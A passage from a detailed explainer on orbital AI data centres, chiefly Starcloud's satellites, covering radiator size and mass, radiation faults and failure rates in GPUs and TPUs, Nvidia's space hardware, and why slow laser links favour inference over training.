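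The other possibility is that they meant panel area and had existing hardware in mind. Their 250 watts is close to what the ISS achieves, and a two-sided panel that removed so little would be at about −10°C. The ISS also runs its radiators cold, with ammonia leaving them at about −40°C, according to Forethought. Elbert and colleagues also expect lightweight radiators that could cut the area by up to 30%, and better cooling loops that could cut it by a further 40%. Applied one after the other, these would reduce 800 square metres to 336. BCG and Starcloud would then disagree mainly about when such radiators will be ready.

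The area-to-mass ratio in Starcloud's filing gives an independent hint of the panel area the company plans. Regulators use this ratio, listed as 0.221 square metres per kilogram, to work out how quickly a dead satellite would fall. The area used in the ratio is half the sum of the areas seen from three perpendicular directions. For a three-tonne satellite consisting mostly of thin panels, the ratio implies about 1,300 square metres of panel, including both the solar array and the radiator.

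The white paper's 740-square-metre solar array would leave up to about 590 square metres for the radiator, and an array like Starlink V3's would leave about 300. An 800-square-metre radiator would not fit in either case. Starcloud therefore seems to be planning a radiator of a few hundred square metres, as the physics of a two-sided panel at room temperature or above would suggest. The filing also leaves little room for a much larger array to allow for fast-ageing cells.

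The company's drawings of the 5-gigawatt design show a more optimistic radiator size. Johnston told Bloomberg that the radiator measured about 1 kilometre by 4. Each square metre would have to radiate 1,250 watts, which requires a panel temperature of about 70°C. At the 20°C the founders used in their calculation, even a perfect radiator would need at least 6 square kilometres, and the corrected figure raises that to nearly 10.

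SpaceX appears to be planning for a hot radiator too. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) describes a 150-kilowatt satellite, and Elbert and colleagues put the area of SpaceX's new radiators at 110 square metres. If that is the total area for one satellite and it radiates all 150 kilowatts, each square metre has to radiate about 1,360 watts, and the panels would run at about 80°C. Elbert and colleagues saw the design as a sign that cooling technology may be maturing faster than they had expected.

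### Hotter radiators

A radiator's emission grows with the fourth power of its temperature, so a modest rise in temperature considerably reduces the area needed. The figures here are for a two-sided white panel with one face in the Sun and include the correction for Earth's heat.

| Radiator temperature | Heat removed per m² | Area for 200 kW |
|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 522 W | 383 m² |
| 40°C | 755 W | 265 m² |
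| 60°C | 1,037 W | 193 m² |
| 80°C | 1,374 W | 146 m² |
| 100°C | 1,774 W | 113 m² |

Heat flows only from hotter things to cooler ones, so without extra machinery the chips have to be hotter than the radiator. Forethought reports that modern chips slow down at around 83–85°C to avoid damage, and that the coolant is usually 15–25°C below the chip. The practical limit for the coolant is therefore perhaps 40–60°C. Near the top of that range, the radiator would be half the size it is at 20°C, but the chips would have almost no margin before they slowed down. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that running hot also shortens a chip's life. That is a serious problem on a satellite, where the chips are among the most expensive parts and nobody can replace them.

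A heat pump avoids this conflict by using electricity to move heat from a cooler place to a hotter one, as a refrigerator does. Johnston gave the example of taking coolant from the chips at 60°C and running the radiator at 100°C.

The pump's electricity has to come from extra solar panels, and it ends up as heat that the radiator also has to remove. In Johnston's example, the laws of thermodynamics require the pump to use at least 12% as much power as the heat it moves, or 24 kilowatts for a Starcloud-3. A real pump might need twice that, 48 kilowatts. It would shrink the radiator from 193 to about 140 square metres but require another 180 square metres of solar array. Solar panels weigh less per square metre than radiators, but not by enough to make this worthwhile. Forethought also concluded, from a rough analysis, that heat pumps would not be worth the trouble. They make more sense for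 chips that have to stay cool, because those chips need the largest radiators.

Letting the coolant boil is a more promising improvement. A kilogram of ammonia absorbs about 1,200 kilojoules as it turns to vapour at room temperature, roughly ten times what a kilogram of water absorbs when it warms by 30°C, so the pumps move much less liquid. The vapour also stays at almost the same temperature while it condenses in the radiator. In the white paper's example, the liquid cools from 35°C to 5°C as it passes through the radiator, so the panel averages 20°C. If the whole panel stayed at 35°C, it would need about a quarter less area, and the chips would be no hotter. Feilden and colleagues planned to use loops with boiling coolant where practical, and these loops are the second of the two improvements in the BCG study.

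### The mass of the radiator

A large radiator is a problem mainly because a rocket has to lift it. Benjamin Lee, a computer engineer at the University of Pennsylvania who is not involved with Starcloud, said in Scientific American's *Data Centers in Space Aren’t as Wild as They Sound* that near-constant sunlight is a real advantage, but the radiators add a lot of mass.

The radiators on the ISS remove about 13 watts per kilogram, according to Forethought. At that rate, the radiator for one Starcloud-3 would weigh more than 15 tonnes, five times the planned mass of the whole satellite. But engineers designed the ISS system in the 1990s to cool a crewed station, and it runs at a low temperature. Until recently, few companies had a reason to build anything lighter.

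Forethought estimates that new radiators could reach about 170 to 360 watts per kilogram. The lower figure is for carbon-fibre panels at 20°C that are 1.5 millimetres thick and weigh 2.4 kilograms per square metre, with pipes, pumps and coolant adding another 50% to the weight. The higher figure is for thinner panels with a honeycomb core at 40°C, which weigh 2.4 kilograms per square metre with everything included. Correcting the error in the heat equation lowers the range to about 145 to 315 watts per kilogram.

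| Radiator | Watts per kg | Mass for 200 kW |
|---|---|---|
| ISS | 13 | 15.4 tonnes |
| NASA carbon-composite panels, tested on the ground (Forethought's estimate) | about 90 | 2.2 tonnes |
| Starcloud-2, as Johnston describes it | about 130 | 1.5 tonnes |
| Forethought's panel at 20°C, corrected | 145 | 1.4 tonnes |
| Forethought's panel at 40°C, corrected | 315 | 0.6 tonnes |

The Starcloud-2 figure comes from Johnston, who told Foust that the satellite's radiator has around a tenth of the mass per watt of the one on the ISS. The design is in testing, and nobody outside the company has published measurements. But the figure isn't extravagant, since it falls between the one for the NASA hardware and Forethought's more cautious estimate.

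Even so, a radiator of this kind would not be good enough for Starcloud-3, because it would take up half of the satellite's three tonnes. A solar array like Starlink V3's, at 91 watts per kilogram, would weigh 2.2 tonnes, so the two together would be too heavy. Forethought also models a lighter array, at 189 watts per kilogram, which would weigh about 1.1 tonnes. That would leave about 400 kilograms for the chips, shielding, structure and thrusters, or nothing if the array needed the full reserve for 8% ageing a year.

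To stay within three tonnes, Starcloud will probably have to run the radiator warmer than 20°C and make both the radiator and the solar array lighter than any now in orbit. The thin solar cells described in the white paper would help a great deal. Feilden and colleagues put their output at more than 1,000 watts per kilogram, excluding the weight of the frame and wiring that an array also needs.

Other analysts expect heavier satellites. The launch figures in the BCG study imply 20 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, or four tonnes for 200 kilowatts, compared with 15 kilograms for Starcloud-3. In Forethought's conservative case, the radiator is about 13% of the satellite's mass, which implies about 44 kilograms per kilowatt and a satellite of nearly nine tonnes. The same radiator would be nearly 40% of the mass of a satellite as light as Starcloud-3, so Forethought's finding that cooling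 takes up a small share of the mass depends partly on the rest of the satellite being much heavier than Starcloud intends.

Sources disagree on whether cooling will hold back orbital data centres. Forethought thinks it is unlikely to be a major bottleneck, and expects launch prices to matter more even if radiators never improve on the ISS design. Nishball and colleagues call cooling the largest structural constraint on computing in orbit, and point out that the whole ISS cooling system removes 70 kilowatts of heat, half of what one modern AI server rack gives off. Elbert and colleagues expect cooling to remain one of the main bottlenecks. They rate it at level 6 (a working prototype in realistic conditions) on NASA's nine-level technology readiness scale, and expect it to take five to ten years to reach level 9 (a system proven in actual missions).

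These views can both be right. No one in the dispute doubts that a large enough radiator would work. Forethought considered what a good radiator would weigh and cost once built, and the BCG team also considered how long it would take to build one. BCG's estimate, made in August 2026, was 2031 to 2036. If both are right, the delay matters more to Starcloud than the weight or cost, because the company hopes to fly Starcloud-3 by 2028 to 2030.

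### What Starcloud has tested

Starcloud-1 did not test the cooling system that the later satellites need. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that the company had submerged the satellite's electronics in a phase-change material, which absorbs heat as it melts, and that the satellite could not run continuously as a result. A kilogram of paraffin wax, a common phase-change material, absorbs about 200 kilojoules as it melts, which is the heat a 700-watt chip produces in just under five minutes. The chip then has to stop while the wax slowly cools and solidifies. Running in bursts might also explain why Johnston has given two power figures for the satellite, 1 kilowatt and about 80 watts.

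So although the H100 worked in orbit, the flight gave almost no evidence that Starcloud can keep one cool around the clock.

Starcloud-2 is meant to provide that evidence. It will have a pumped liquid loop and a radiator that unfolds after launch. Johnston said in the same interview that the system had worked in chambers that reproduce the temperatures and vacuum of space. Ground tests are less reliable for showing how a large, light structure unfolds, because gravity pulls on it, and they don't show how the loop behaves after months of weightlessness, radiation and small impacts.

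For 8 kilowatts, the radiator would need about 15 square metres at the corrected figure for 20°C, or 32 at BCG's ratio. *Starclouds and Space Unicorns*, a newsletter post, calls it the largest radiator anyone will have deployed in space. It can't be the largest by total area, since Nishball and colleagues give a radiator area of 325 square metres for the ISS. It may be large for a commercial satellite, although communications satellites in higher orbits have used smaller deployable radiators for decades.

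Johnston described the step from this radiator to the one on Starcloud-3 as "just scaling it up" and "pretty simple". The heat load will grow 25 times, and so will the radiator's area if its temperature stays the same. A bigger radiator needs longer pipes and stronger pumps, and it has more hinges and joints that could jam or leak. It is also more likely to be hit by tiny pieces of debris. A small hole in a solar panel reduces power slightly, but a hole in a coolant pipe could shut down the whole satellite unless valves can close off the damaged section.

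No one has flown a radiator of the kind Starcloud-3 needs. The International Space Station's system has about the right area, but it removes only a third of the heat that Starcloud-3 would need to shed and weighs far too much. Starcloud-2, now due in 2027, would test the company's lightweight design at 4% of Starcloud-3's power.

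## AI chips in orbit: test results, radiation and the lack of repair

Starcloud-1 couldn't cool its H100 continuously, but it let the company test whether a chip made for an air-conditioned building would work in orbit at all. Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU* describes the flight's main purpose as finding out whether a high-power GPU runs reliably in a vacuum, under radiation and through repeated heating and cooling.

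### The Starcloud-1 experiment

Starcloud designed, built and launched the 60-kilogram satellite in 21 months, according to Ex Terra's *Space Infrastructure Startup Raises $170 Million in Series A Round*. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that it carries five Nvidia GPUs and that the H100 is the one "that gets the press".

Starcloud-1 launched on SpaceX's Bandwagon-4 rideshare into an orbit tilted about 45 degrees to the equator, and it spends part of most orbits in shadow. Starcloud's later satellites will fly nearly over the poles, where Earth's magnetic field deflects fewer particles, so they will face more radiation than Starcloud-1 has.

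An H100 can draw up to 700 watts. If the satellite's average power is about 80 watts, the lower of Johnston's two figures, the chip can run at full power for at most 11% of the time, even if nothing else on board uses electricity. Starcloud does not appear to have published how many hours the chip has run.

Starcloud says on its web page that in December 2025 the satellite became the first spacecraft to train a large language model, "the nano GPT model from Andrej Karpathy". NanoGPT is a short, free program that Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote to teach people how language models work. Its starter example trains a model with about 10 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One A100, the data-centre GPU that Nvidia sold before the H100, can train this model on the works of Shakespeare in about three minutes.

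The same program can also train a model with 124 million parameters, which takes eight A100s about four days. Starcloud hasn't said which size it trained, but it was probably close to the starter example. A single H100 would need roughly two weeks of non-stop running to train the larger model, or more than three months if it ran 11% of the time, and Starcloud announced its result within two months of launch.

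Commercial models are much larger. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and took about 31 million H100-hours to train. The same training would take Starcloud-1's single H100 about 3,500 years. The hard part of such a run is keeping thousands of chips working together, which Starcloud-1 can't test.

Starcloud also ran an already trained Google model on the H100. The company's August press release, reprinted by Offshore Source, calls it Gemini, Google's main commercial model, which customers use through Google's own services. Payload calls it Gemma, a family of much smaller models that anyone can download. Starcloud's web page mentions "a version of Gemini", but it also quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs the Google laboratory that makes both, congratulating Starcloud on using "our highly efficient open source Gemma models". His statement shows that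 the model was Gemma. The largest Gemma models available at the time had 27 billion parameters and would fit in the memory of one H100.

The press release adds that the satellite demonstrated fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new data. It gives no details.

The only reliability result comes from Johnston, who told Sequoia Capital that the H100 had not yet had a fault that required a restart. He said the power delivery and solid-state drives might need more attention. Starcloud has not published error counts, temperatures or uptime records.

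Johnston gave the interview soon after the February 2026 FCC filing, so the satellite had been in orbit for about four months. Running 11% of the time, the H100 would have operated for about two weeks in total. A chip that averaged one fault every five days would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of showing none in two weeks. The result rules out constant failure in orbit, which was a real possibility before the flight, but it can't show that the chip is as reliable as one on the ground.

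### "First" and "100 times"

Some of Starcloud's claims to be first are better supported than others. It was apparently the first to fly an H100, and Payload knows of no other company operating one in orbit. Its press release's claim to have "trained the first AI model in space" is too broad, because a team led by Vít Růžička at the University of Oxford reported in 2023 that it had trained a small image-analysis model aboard a satellite. On its web page, Starcloud makes the narrower claim that it trained the first language model on a spacecraft, which is more likely to be true.

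Smaller GPUs had also flown. *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision* (2024) describes them as still rare on spacecraft and mostly limited to short missions, but gives several examples, including the GPU in the phone processor on NASA's Mars helicopter, Ingenuity. Johnston said his co-founder Oltean had launched a number of GPUs before Starcloud.

The press release's figure of "approximately 100x more powerful GPU compute" than anything previously in orbit is based on chip specifications, not on measurements from the flight. The multiple depends on which older chip is used for comparison. By Nvidia's figures for peak speed, an H100 is more than 500 times as fast as a Jetson TX2 NX, a small GPU computer that several satellites have carried, but only 30 to 40 times as fast as the newer Jetson Orin NX. Peak speed also doesn't account for how much of the time a chip can run,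 and one that runs 11% of the time does about a ninth of the work it would do running continuously.

### How radiation harms a chip

Satellites in low Earth orbit encounter protons and electrons trapped by Earth's magnetic field, particles the Sun throws out during storms, and cosmic rays from outside the solar system. They meet most of the trapped protons over the South Atlantic, where the radiation belt comes closest to Earth's surface.

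Some radiation damage builds up over years. Particles leave electric charge in a chip's insulating layers, which makes its transistors switch less cleanly and leak more current. Engineers measure the accumulated dose in rads; one rad is a hundredth of a joule of energy absorbed per kilogram. *Orbital Data Centers Have a Silicon Problem Nobody Is Pricing*, an essay on chip reliability, puts the five-year dose in a 550-kilometre orbit at a few thousand rads behind light shielding, a dose that many commercial chips tolerate.

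A single particle can also cause an immediate error by leaving a trail of charge as it passes through a transistor. The charge may turn a stored 0 into a 1. A flipped bit in a model's parameters may make one answer slightly wrong, while a flipped bit in the circuits that control the chip may make it hang until something resets it. A wrong result that triggers no warning is called silent data corruption.

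Latch-up is more dangerous. The particle switches on an unintended path between the power supply and ground, and current keeps flowing through it until the power goes off. If that takes too long, the heat can destroy the circuit. The core of a modern processor runs at a voltage usually too low to sustain a latch-up, but the circuits around it, including power converters and drive controllers, run at higher voltages. This may be one reason Johnston worries more about power delivery and drives than about the H100 itself.

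### Google's test in a proton beam

The most detailed published measurements on a data-centre AI chip come from Project Suncatcher, Google's study of computing satellites. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of Trillium, a version of the tensor processing unit (TPU) that Google designs for its own AI work. The researchers placed a working TPU system in a beam of 67-megaelectronvolt protons at a cyclotron in Davis, California, and ran memory tests, calculations and a language-type model while the beam was on.

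The team estimated that a chip in a dawn-dusk orbit, behind the equivalent of 10 millimetres of aluminium, would receive about 150 rads a year, or 750 over five years. The high-bandwidth memory stacked beside the processor was the most sensitive to accumulated dose and began to show irregularities at 2,000 rads, almost three times the five-year dose. The other tests kept running correctly up to 15,000 rads, the highest dose the team tried, and nothing failed permanently from accumulated dose.

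The team also measured the average radiation dose needed to cause each kind of sudden fault. The table converts those doses to time in orbit. The last column is for a satellite with 100 chips. A 200-kilowatt Starcloud-3 could power 105 if each chip used as much electricity as the GPUs in the reference design by Nishball and colleagues.

| Fault | Average dose per fault | One chip | 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
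| Silent wrong result | 17 rads | One every 41 days | About 2.4 a day |
| Memory error too large to correct | 44 rads | One every 107 days | About one a day |
| Chip hangs or crashes | 5,000 rads | One every 33 years | About three a year |

The processor and ordinary memory in the host computer, which feeds work to the TPUs, each caused a crash about once per 400 to 450 rads, or roughly once every three years.

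Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider the silent errors acceptable for inference. A chip that answers one request a second would get about one answer in 3 million wrong. They leave open whether the errors are acceptable for training, because a wrong number can spread from one chip to the rest. At the same rate, a training run on 10,000 chips would have about ten silent errors an hour.

Johnston similarly thinks most flipped bits make no difference during inference, because a chatbot asked twice for a poem writes two different poems of equal quality. That is reasonable for poems but less reassuring for work with one right answer, such as code or a calculation. Even there, at the rate Google measured, radiation would cause far fewer mistakes than the model ordinarily makes.

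The accumulated-dose result is encouraging for the use of commercial chips in orbit, but the test has limits. Google used only protons, and heavier cosmic-ray particles are more likely to cause latch-up because they deposit much more charge along their paths. The beam could also deliver five years' worth of radiation in anything from 45 seconds to about six hours, far faster than the chips would receive it in space. Starcloud's filing allows orbits up to 850 kilometres, where the trapped protons are denser than at the 650 kilometres in Google's design.

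The results may not carry over to newer chips either. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that each generation of chips used to be less sensitive to sudden faults than the last, but this trend stops beyond the 5-nanometre generation. The H100 belongs roughly to that generation. Nvidia's Rubin chips, which are meant to follow it into orbit, use a newer 3-nanometre process.

Johnston said Starcloud had also run its own beam tests, two rounds with protons in Knoxville and one with heavy ions at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and could reproduce five years of radiation in 24 hours. The heavy-ion round would help fill the main gap in Google's work, but Starcloud has kept its findings private. When asked what had surprised him, Johnston said the findings were core intellectual property.

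### Measurements on GPUs in orbit

*Learning in Orbit* (2026) is a rare published record of a GPU over a full year in space. The researchers used a Jetson TX2 NX to train and run a small image model on a spacecraft. They checked every file on its drive six and twelve months after launch and found no corruption, and they noticed no sign of radiation faults during their experiments.

The drive was on for only about 45 hours that year, and the team did not run tests designed to catch wrong calculations. At the dose rate Google estimated, it would have received less than one rad in that time. Even the much larger TPU would have had only about a 4% chance of a silent error over the same period, so a clean record was likely.

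By the same calculation, Starcloud-1's H100 should have about one silent error a year if it behaves like Google's TPU, receives 150 rads a year and runs 11% of the time. Starcloud would notice the error only by checking the chip's results against a second calculation. One GPU running part-time therefore produces too few errors to measure the error rate well. Testing chips in particle beams or putting more of them in orbit would give better figures.

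### Defences and what they cost

Shielding stops the slower protons and electrons, so it mainly reduces the accumulated dose. The 10 millimetres of aluminium in Google's estimate weighs 27 kilograms per square metre. A box one metre on each side would need about 160 kilograms of it, which is around 5% of the mass of a three-tonne Starcloud-3 and 40% of the roughly 400 kilograms that the solar array and radiator might leave for everything else. Shielding does little against the most energetic cosmic rays, and fast particles that strike it can produce many new ones.

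Radiation-hardened chips use special designs and manufacturing to resist both kinds of damage. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules them out for orbital data centres because they are expensive, slower and several manufacturing generations behind commercial chips. Nobody sells a hardened equivalent of an H100. The paper lists two hardened chips that Starlink satellites use, but Nishball and colleagues cite Starlink as proof that a constellation doesn't need expensive hardened processors. Both could be right if SpaceX hardens only a few critical parts.

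Operators of commercial chips instead accept that faults will happen and try to catch them. Error-correcting memory stores check bits with the data, typically 8 for every 64, so that it can repair one flipped bit and detect two. This takes one-eighth more storage and reduces speed very little. Data-centre GPUs already have this protection, but it doesn't cover calculations, and in Google's test most of the silent errors came from the processor's logic and its small internal memory. The reliable way to catch those errors is to do the work twice and compare the results, which halves the useful speed.

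Satellites guard against hangs with a watchdog, a timer that resets the computer if it stops reporting. Protecting against latch-up requires a circuit that detects a jump in current and cuts the power within a fraction of a second. The jump is harder to detect on a large GPU than on a small controller, because the GPU normally draws hundreds of amps and an extra amp or two is easy to miss.

A long training run also needs checkpoints, regular copies of the model from which the run can resume after a fault. Saving too often wastes time and saving too rarely means repeating more work. A standard approximation for the best interval is:

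T = √(2 × S × M)

S is the time it takes to save a copy and M is the average time between faults that stop the run. At Google's rates for memory errors and crashes, a run on 100 chips would stop about once a day. If a save takes one minute, the best interval is about 55 minutes, and the saves and repeated work take up a little under 4% of the time. A run on 10,000 chips would stop every 15 minutes and lose more than a third of its time. Inference needs no checkpoints because the operator can send a failed request again.

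Nishball and colleagues assume that temporary radiation faults leave orbital computing available 95% of the time. Google's measurements suggest this is cautious, because even if each serious fault stopped all 100 of a satellite's chips for ten minutes, the satellite would lose less than 1% of its computing time. Solar storms could raise the loss, and Nvidia's chips may be more sensitive to radiation than Google's. The 95% figure is still a guess, because no one has published uptime figures from orbit.

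### Five years without repair

Most chip failures in data centres have causes unrelated to radiation, such as worn solder joints, faulty memory and bad power supplies. On the ground, a technician replaces the part. Johnston told Sequoia Capital that Starcloud won't have robotic maintenance for at least the first few generations of satellites. Instead, it will duplicate critical systems and install extra units of the parts that wear out.

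Each year, 3–6% of the GPUs in a ground cluster have failures that need a person to intervene, according to Nishball and colleagues. If the same share fails in orbit and nobody can replace them, the share still working after t years is:

W = (1 − f)ᵗ

W is the share still working and f is the share that fails each year. If 3% fail each year, the share still working after five years is 0.97⁵, or 86%. The table also includes a hypothetical rate of 9%, in case launch vibration and radiation raise the failure rate to 1.5 times the upper figure.

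| GPUs that fail each year | Still working after five years | Average over the five years | Eight-GPU servers with no failed GPU after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 93% | 30% |
| 6% | 73% | 86% | 8% |
| 9% (hypothetical) | 62% | 80% | 2% |

A Starcloud-3 that began with 100 GPUs would therefore have 86 or 73 still working after five years. The loss of total computing over that period would be smaller, at 7–14%, because the GPUs that fail still do work before they fail.

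The last column matters if one dead GPU can disable others. Nvidia commonly sells GPUs in servers of eight that share a circuit board, power supply and cooling. If a single failure disabled the whole server, fewer than a third of the servers would survive five years even at the lower rate. A satellite therefore needs switches and software that can disconnect a dead chip and keep the others running. It also needs spare pumps and power converters, because the failure of one in use could stop every chip.

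These rates are only a starting point for estimating failures in orbit. Some repairs on the ground are minor, such as reseating a loose cable, but in orbit a loose cable would be as permanent a failure as a burnt-out chip. However, new electronics often fail early, so an operator can run the chips hard for several weeks before launch and replace the weak ones. Nishball and colleagues include the cost of this burn-in for their orbital servers.

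They also assume 20% spare GPUs in orbit, compared with up to 5% on the ground. At a failure rate of 3% a year, that reserve would last about six years. At 6%, it would last about three, and a satellite would need 36% spares to keep its full capacity for five years. In their model, the 20% spares and 95% availability together add about 26% to the cost of each useful hour of computing, compared with 5% for the equivalent adjustment on the ground.

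Johnston thinks reliability is the most important criticism of orbital data centres, though few people raise it. He said that even a "10 percent higher failure rate" than on the ground would cancel out the savings on energy. If he meant a rise from 3% a year to 3.3%, his claim is much too pessimistic, because the increase would reduce total computing over five years by less than 1%. He more likely meant losing an extra tenth of the chips. In the model by Nishball and colleagues, electricity and other running costs make up about 9% of the hourly cost of a GPU on the ground, so losing a tenth of the chips' working time would cancel out the benefit of free power.

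He also suggested that satellites might work longer than the planned five or six years, since their energy is free once they are in orbit. After ten years without repair, 74% of the GPUs would still work at the lower failure rate and 54% at the higher one. By then the chips would also be several generations out of date.

### Nvidia's hardware for space

Nvidia is now designing equipment for orbit, so Starcloud may not have to keep adapting chips made for use on Earth. The two companies announced in March 2026 that they were working together on the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module, which Payload describes as Nvidia's first GPU built for space. Vera and Rubin are Nvidia's current processor and GPU designs for data centres.

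Starcloud hopes to fly the module in late 2028, but Nvidia still has to build the chip. Johnston's engineers are working on where to put the shielding, how to protect the hardware from launch vibration, and how hot the chip should run, which determines the size of the radiator. The two Starcloud-2 satellites are booked for 2027, too early to carry the module. Starcloud-3 might miss the late 2028 target, because Johnston's more recent estimate for its launch is 2029 or 2030.

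Kyber Galaxy, the 72-GPU system that Nvidia unveiled on 1 December 2026, is much larger. Nvidia designed it with SpaceX, and its Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors work as one machine. TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) describes it as a modified version of the rack Nvidia sells for data centres on the ground.

*Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit* (Faisal, 2026) gives the weight of the Vera Rubin system as about half a tonne. The system tolerates radiation and can recover from flipped bits. It has no internal cables that could shake loose during launch, and its materials give off very little gas in a vacuum. SpaceX plans to launch the first one in 2027, so nobody has yet tested these features in orbit.

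| | Space-1 Vera Rubin Module | Kyber Galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| Made public | March 2026 | December 2026 |
| Company working with Nvidia | Starcloud | SpaceX |
| First flight | Late 2028, if Starcloud's hopes work out | Planned for 2027 |

Both products use the Rubin design, but neither Nvidia nor Starcloud appears to have explained how they relate. The module could be a smaller product for satellites that can't carry a whole rack. Nvidia could also have merged its work on the module into the new system, or could drop the module. If the published dates hold, SpaceX will have Rubin chips in orbit about a year before Starcloud does. That would make Starcloud's satellites less valuable to Nvidia for early tests of its space hardware.

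Nvidia (2026) presents Kyber Galaxy as a reference architecture, a design that space companies other than SpaceX can also build on. Wall (2026), in *The heart of Starmind*, also expects that it could go into other companies' AI spacecraft. Starcloud could in principle use it in Starcloud-3. It weighs half a tonne, which is a sixth of the satellite's planned mass and more than the 400 kilograms left over with the heavier solar array and radiator. The equivalent ground rack with Nvidia's previous generation of GPUs draws about 140 kilowatts, and Rubin chips need more, so a 200-kilowatt satellite could run one such system at most.

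## Data links, suitable AI work and paying customers

Starcloud plans to reach its satellites through SpaceX's Starlink network. In May 2026 it ordered more than 50 of Starlink's Mini Laser terminals, enough for two on each of at least 25 satellites. According to SpaceNews' *Starcloud orders Starlink lasers for orbital data center network*, Johnston expects most of those satellites to be Starcloud-3s.

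### How a job reaches a satellite and returns

Suppose someone sends a question to a chatbot running on a Starcloud satellite. The question travels over the internet to a Starlink ground station, which sends it by radio to a Starlink satellite. That satellite passes it by laser to others, until one within range of the Starcloud satellite delivers it. The answer comes back the same way.

The first and last legs, between the ground and the satellites, use radio because clouds block laser light. Heavy rain weakens radio signals but seldom cuts them off. Lasers work well between satellites because there is no weather there.

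A satellite with no such relay must wait to pass over a ground station before it can send its data. At an altitude of 650 kilometres, it stays in good view of one station for about nine minutes at most. Johnston gave Sequoia Capital the example of a radar satellite that collects 5 gigabytes of data a second but sends down only about 1 gigabit (an eighth of a gigabyte) a second. In nine minutes it could send about 68 gigabytes, which it collects in 14 seconds. He said operators throw away or never use about 90% of what such satellites record.

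The table compares these links with those inside an H100 cluster on the ground. The delay is only the signal's one-way travel time.

| Link | Speed each way | Distance | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio to a ground station (Johnston's example) | 1 Gbit/s | 650–2,000 km | 2–7 milliseconds |
| Starlink Mini Laser | 25 Gbit/s | Up to 4,000 km | Up to 13 milliseconds |
| Network connection of one GPU in a ground cluster | 400 Gbit/s | About 100 m | 0.5 microseconds |
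| Direct link between GPUs in one server | 3,600 Gbit/s | Under 1 m | A few nanoseconds |

The Mini Laser can send data faster over shorter distances, according to Starcloud. Few satellites outside SpaceX's own network have used it so far. SpaceNews reports that the Haven-1 space station, which was due to carry the lasers in 2025, will not launch before 2027. Muon Space's first satellite with the same terminals is due in early 2027.

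Johnston told Sequoia Capital that users would see delays of under 50 milliseconds, as they do with Starlink. That will not always be true in a dawn-dusk orbit, because the satellites only pass over places where the Sun is near the horizon. A user with the Sun directly overhead is a quarter of the way round the world from all of them. The signal would have to travel nearly 12,000 kilometres each way, and the round trip would take about 80 milliseconds, not counting time in Starlink's routers. With the Sun halfway up the sky, the round trip would take about 40 milliseconds.

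For most AI work this hardly matters, since a chatbot usually takes longer than that to start its answer. Johnston was more careful with Foust, describing the market as inference that can tolerate delays of more than 50 milliseconds, such as writing code, office paperwork and customer service. But the software that assigns the work will have to track the satellites' positions. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) argues more broadly that such software needs constant information about each satellite's orbit and physical condition.

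### Why training needs faster links than inference

In a common way of training a large model, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different text. At every step, each group calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how to adjust each of the model's parameters. The groups then have to average their gradients before the next step. With an efficient method of exchange, the time this takes is roughly:

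T = 2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × G ÷ B

T is the time in seconds, N is the number of groups, G is the size of the gradient in gigabytes, and B is the speed of each group's link in gigabytes per second.

If a model with 70 billion parameters were trained across ten satellites with 100 H100s each, the gradient would be 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and each satellite would have to send 252 gigabytes at every step (2 × 0.9 × 140). A 25-gigabit-per-second laser carries 3.125 gigabytes a second, so this would take 81 seconds. On the ground, 100 GPUs with a 400-gigabit-per-second connection each can together send 5,000 gigabytes a second, so the same exchange would take 0.05 seconds.

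The calculations in each step would take about four seconds if each chip runs at a realistic 400 trillion operations a second and the system processes 4 million tokens (fragments of words) per step. Over the laser links, the chips would sit idle about 95% of the time. Meta trained a model of this size, a version of Llama 3.1, on about 15 trillion tokens, which would be 3.75 million steps. The calculations would take six months, and the exchanges would add about two days on the ground or nine and a half years in orbit.

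Using both of a satellite's lasers would at best halve the nine and a half years. Exchanging results less often would save much more time. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each group trains by itself for hundreds of steps before sharing its results. With one exchange every 500 steps, the ten satellites would compute for 35 minutes and then communicate for 81 seconds, so communication would take up less than 4% of the time.

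So slow links don't rule out all training in orbit. But models trained with DiLoCo tend to get slightly worse as the number of groups grows, and a run on 100,000 chips would need about a thousand satellites. Larger models also have larger gradients. Forethought concludes that the links between satellites will probably confine orbital data centres to inference, at least early on.

Getting the training data into orbit is a smaller problem. Fifteen trillion tokens of text come to only about 60 terabytes, which one Mini Laser could send in a little over five hours. An exabyte would take ten years. Feilden and colleagues proposed carrying petabytes or exabytes of data up by rocket in "data shuttles", small modules that would dock with the data centre.

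Inference needs far less communication. If a Starcloud-3 produced a million tokens a second, the text would fill about 0.1% of one laser link. Sending up a new model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about five minutes over the same link. The chips that answer a request still need fast links to each other, but they can all be on the same satellite. SpaceX plans to put Nvidia's 72-GPU system on its first Starmind satellite.

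Johnston told SpaceNews that 25 gigabits a second would give a 200-kilowatt satellite more outside connectivity per watt than the average data centre on the ground. A 100-megawatt data centre would need 12.5 terabits a second to match the satellite's ratio, but Johnston gave no figure for the average. The satellite's link is clearly fast enough for text.

### Flying satellites close together

Google's Project Suncatcher aims to make training possible by shortening the links. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe a cluster of 81 satellites within a radius of 1 kilometre. The distance between nearby satellites would vary from about 100 to 200 metres as they orbit.

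A laser beam spreads as it travels, so the light a receiver catches falls with the square of the distance. Faster signals need more light. At a kilometre or less, enough arrives to use the kind of fibre-optic equipment found in data centres, which sends many signals at once in slightly different colours. Two satellites that close could also run several beams side by side.

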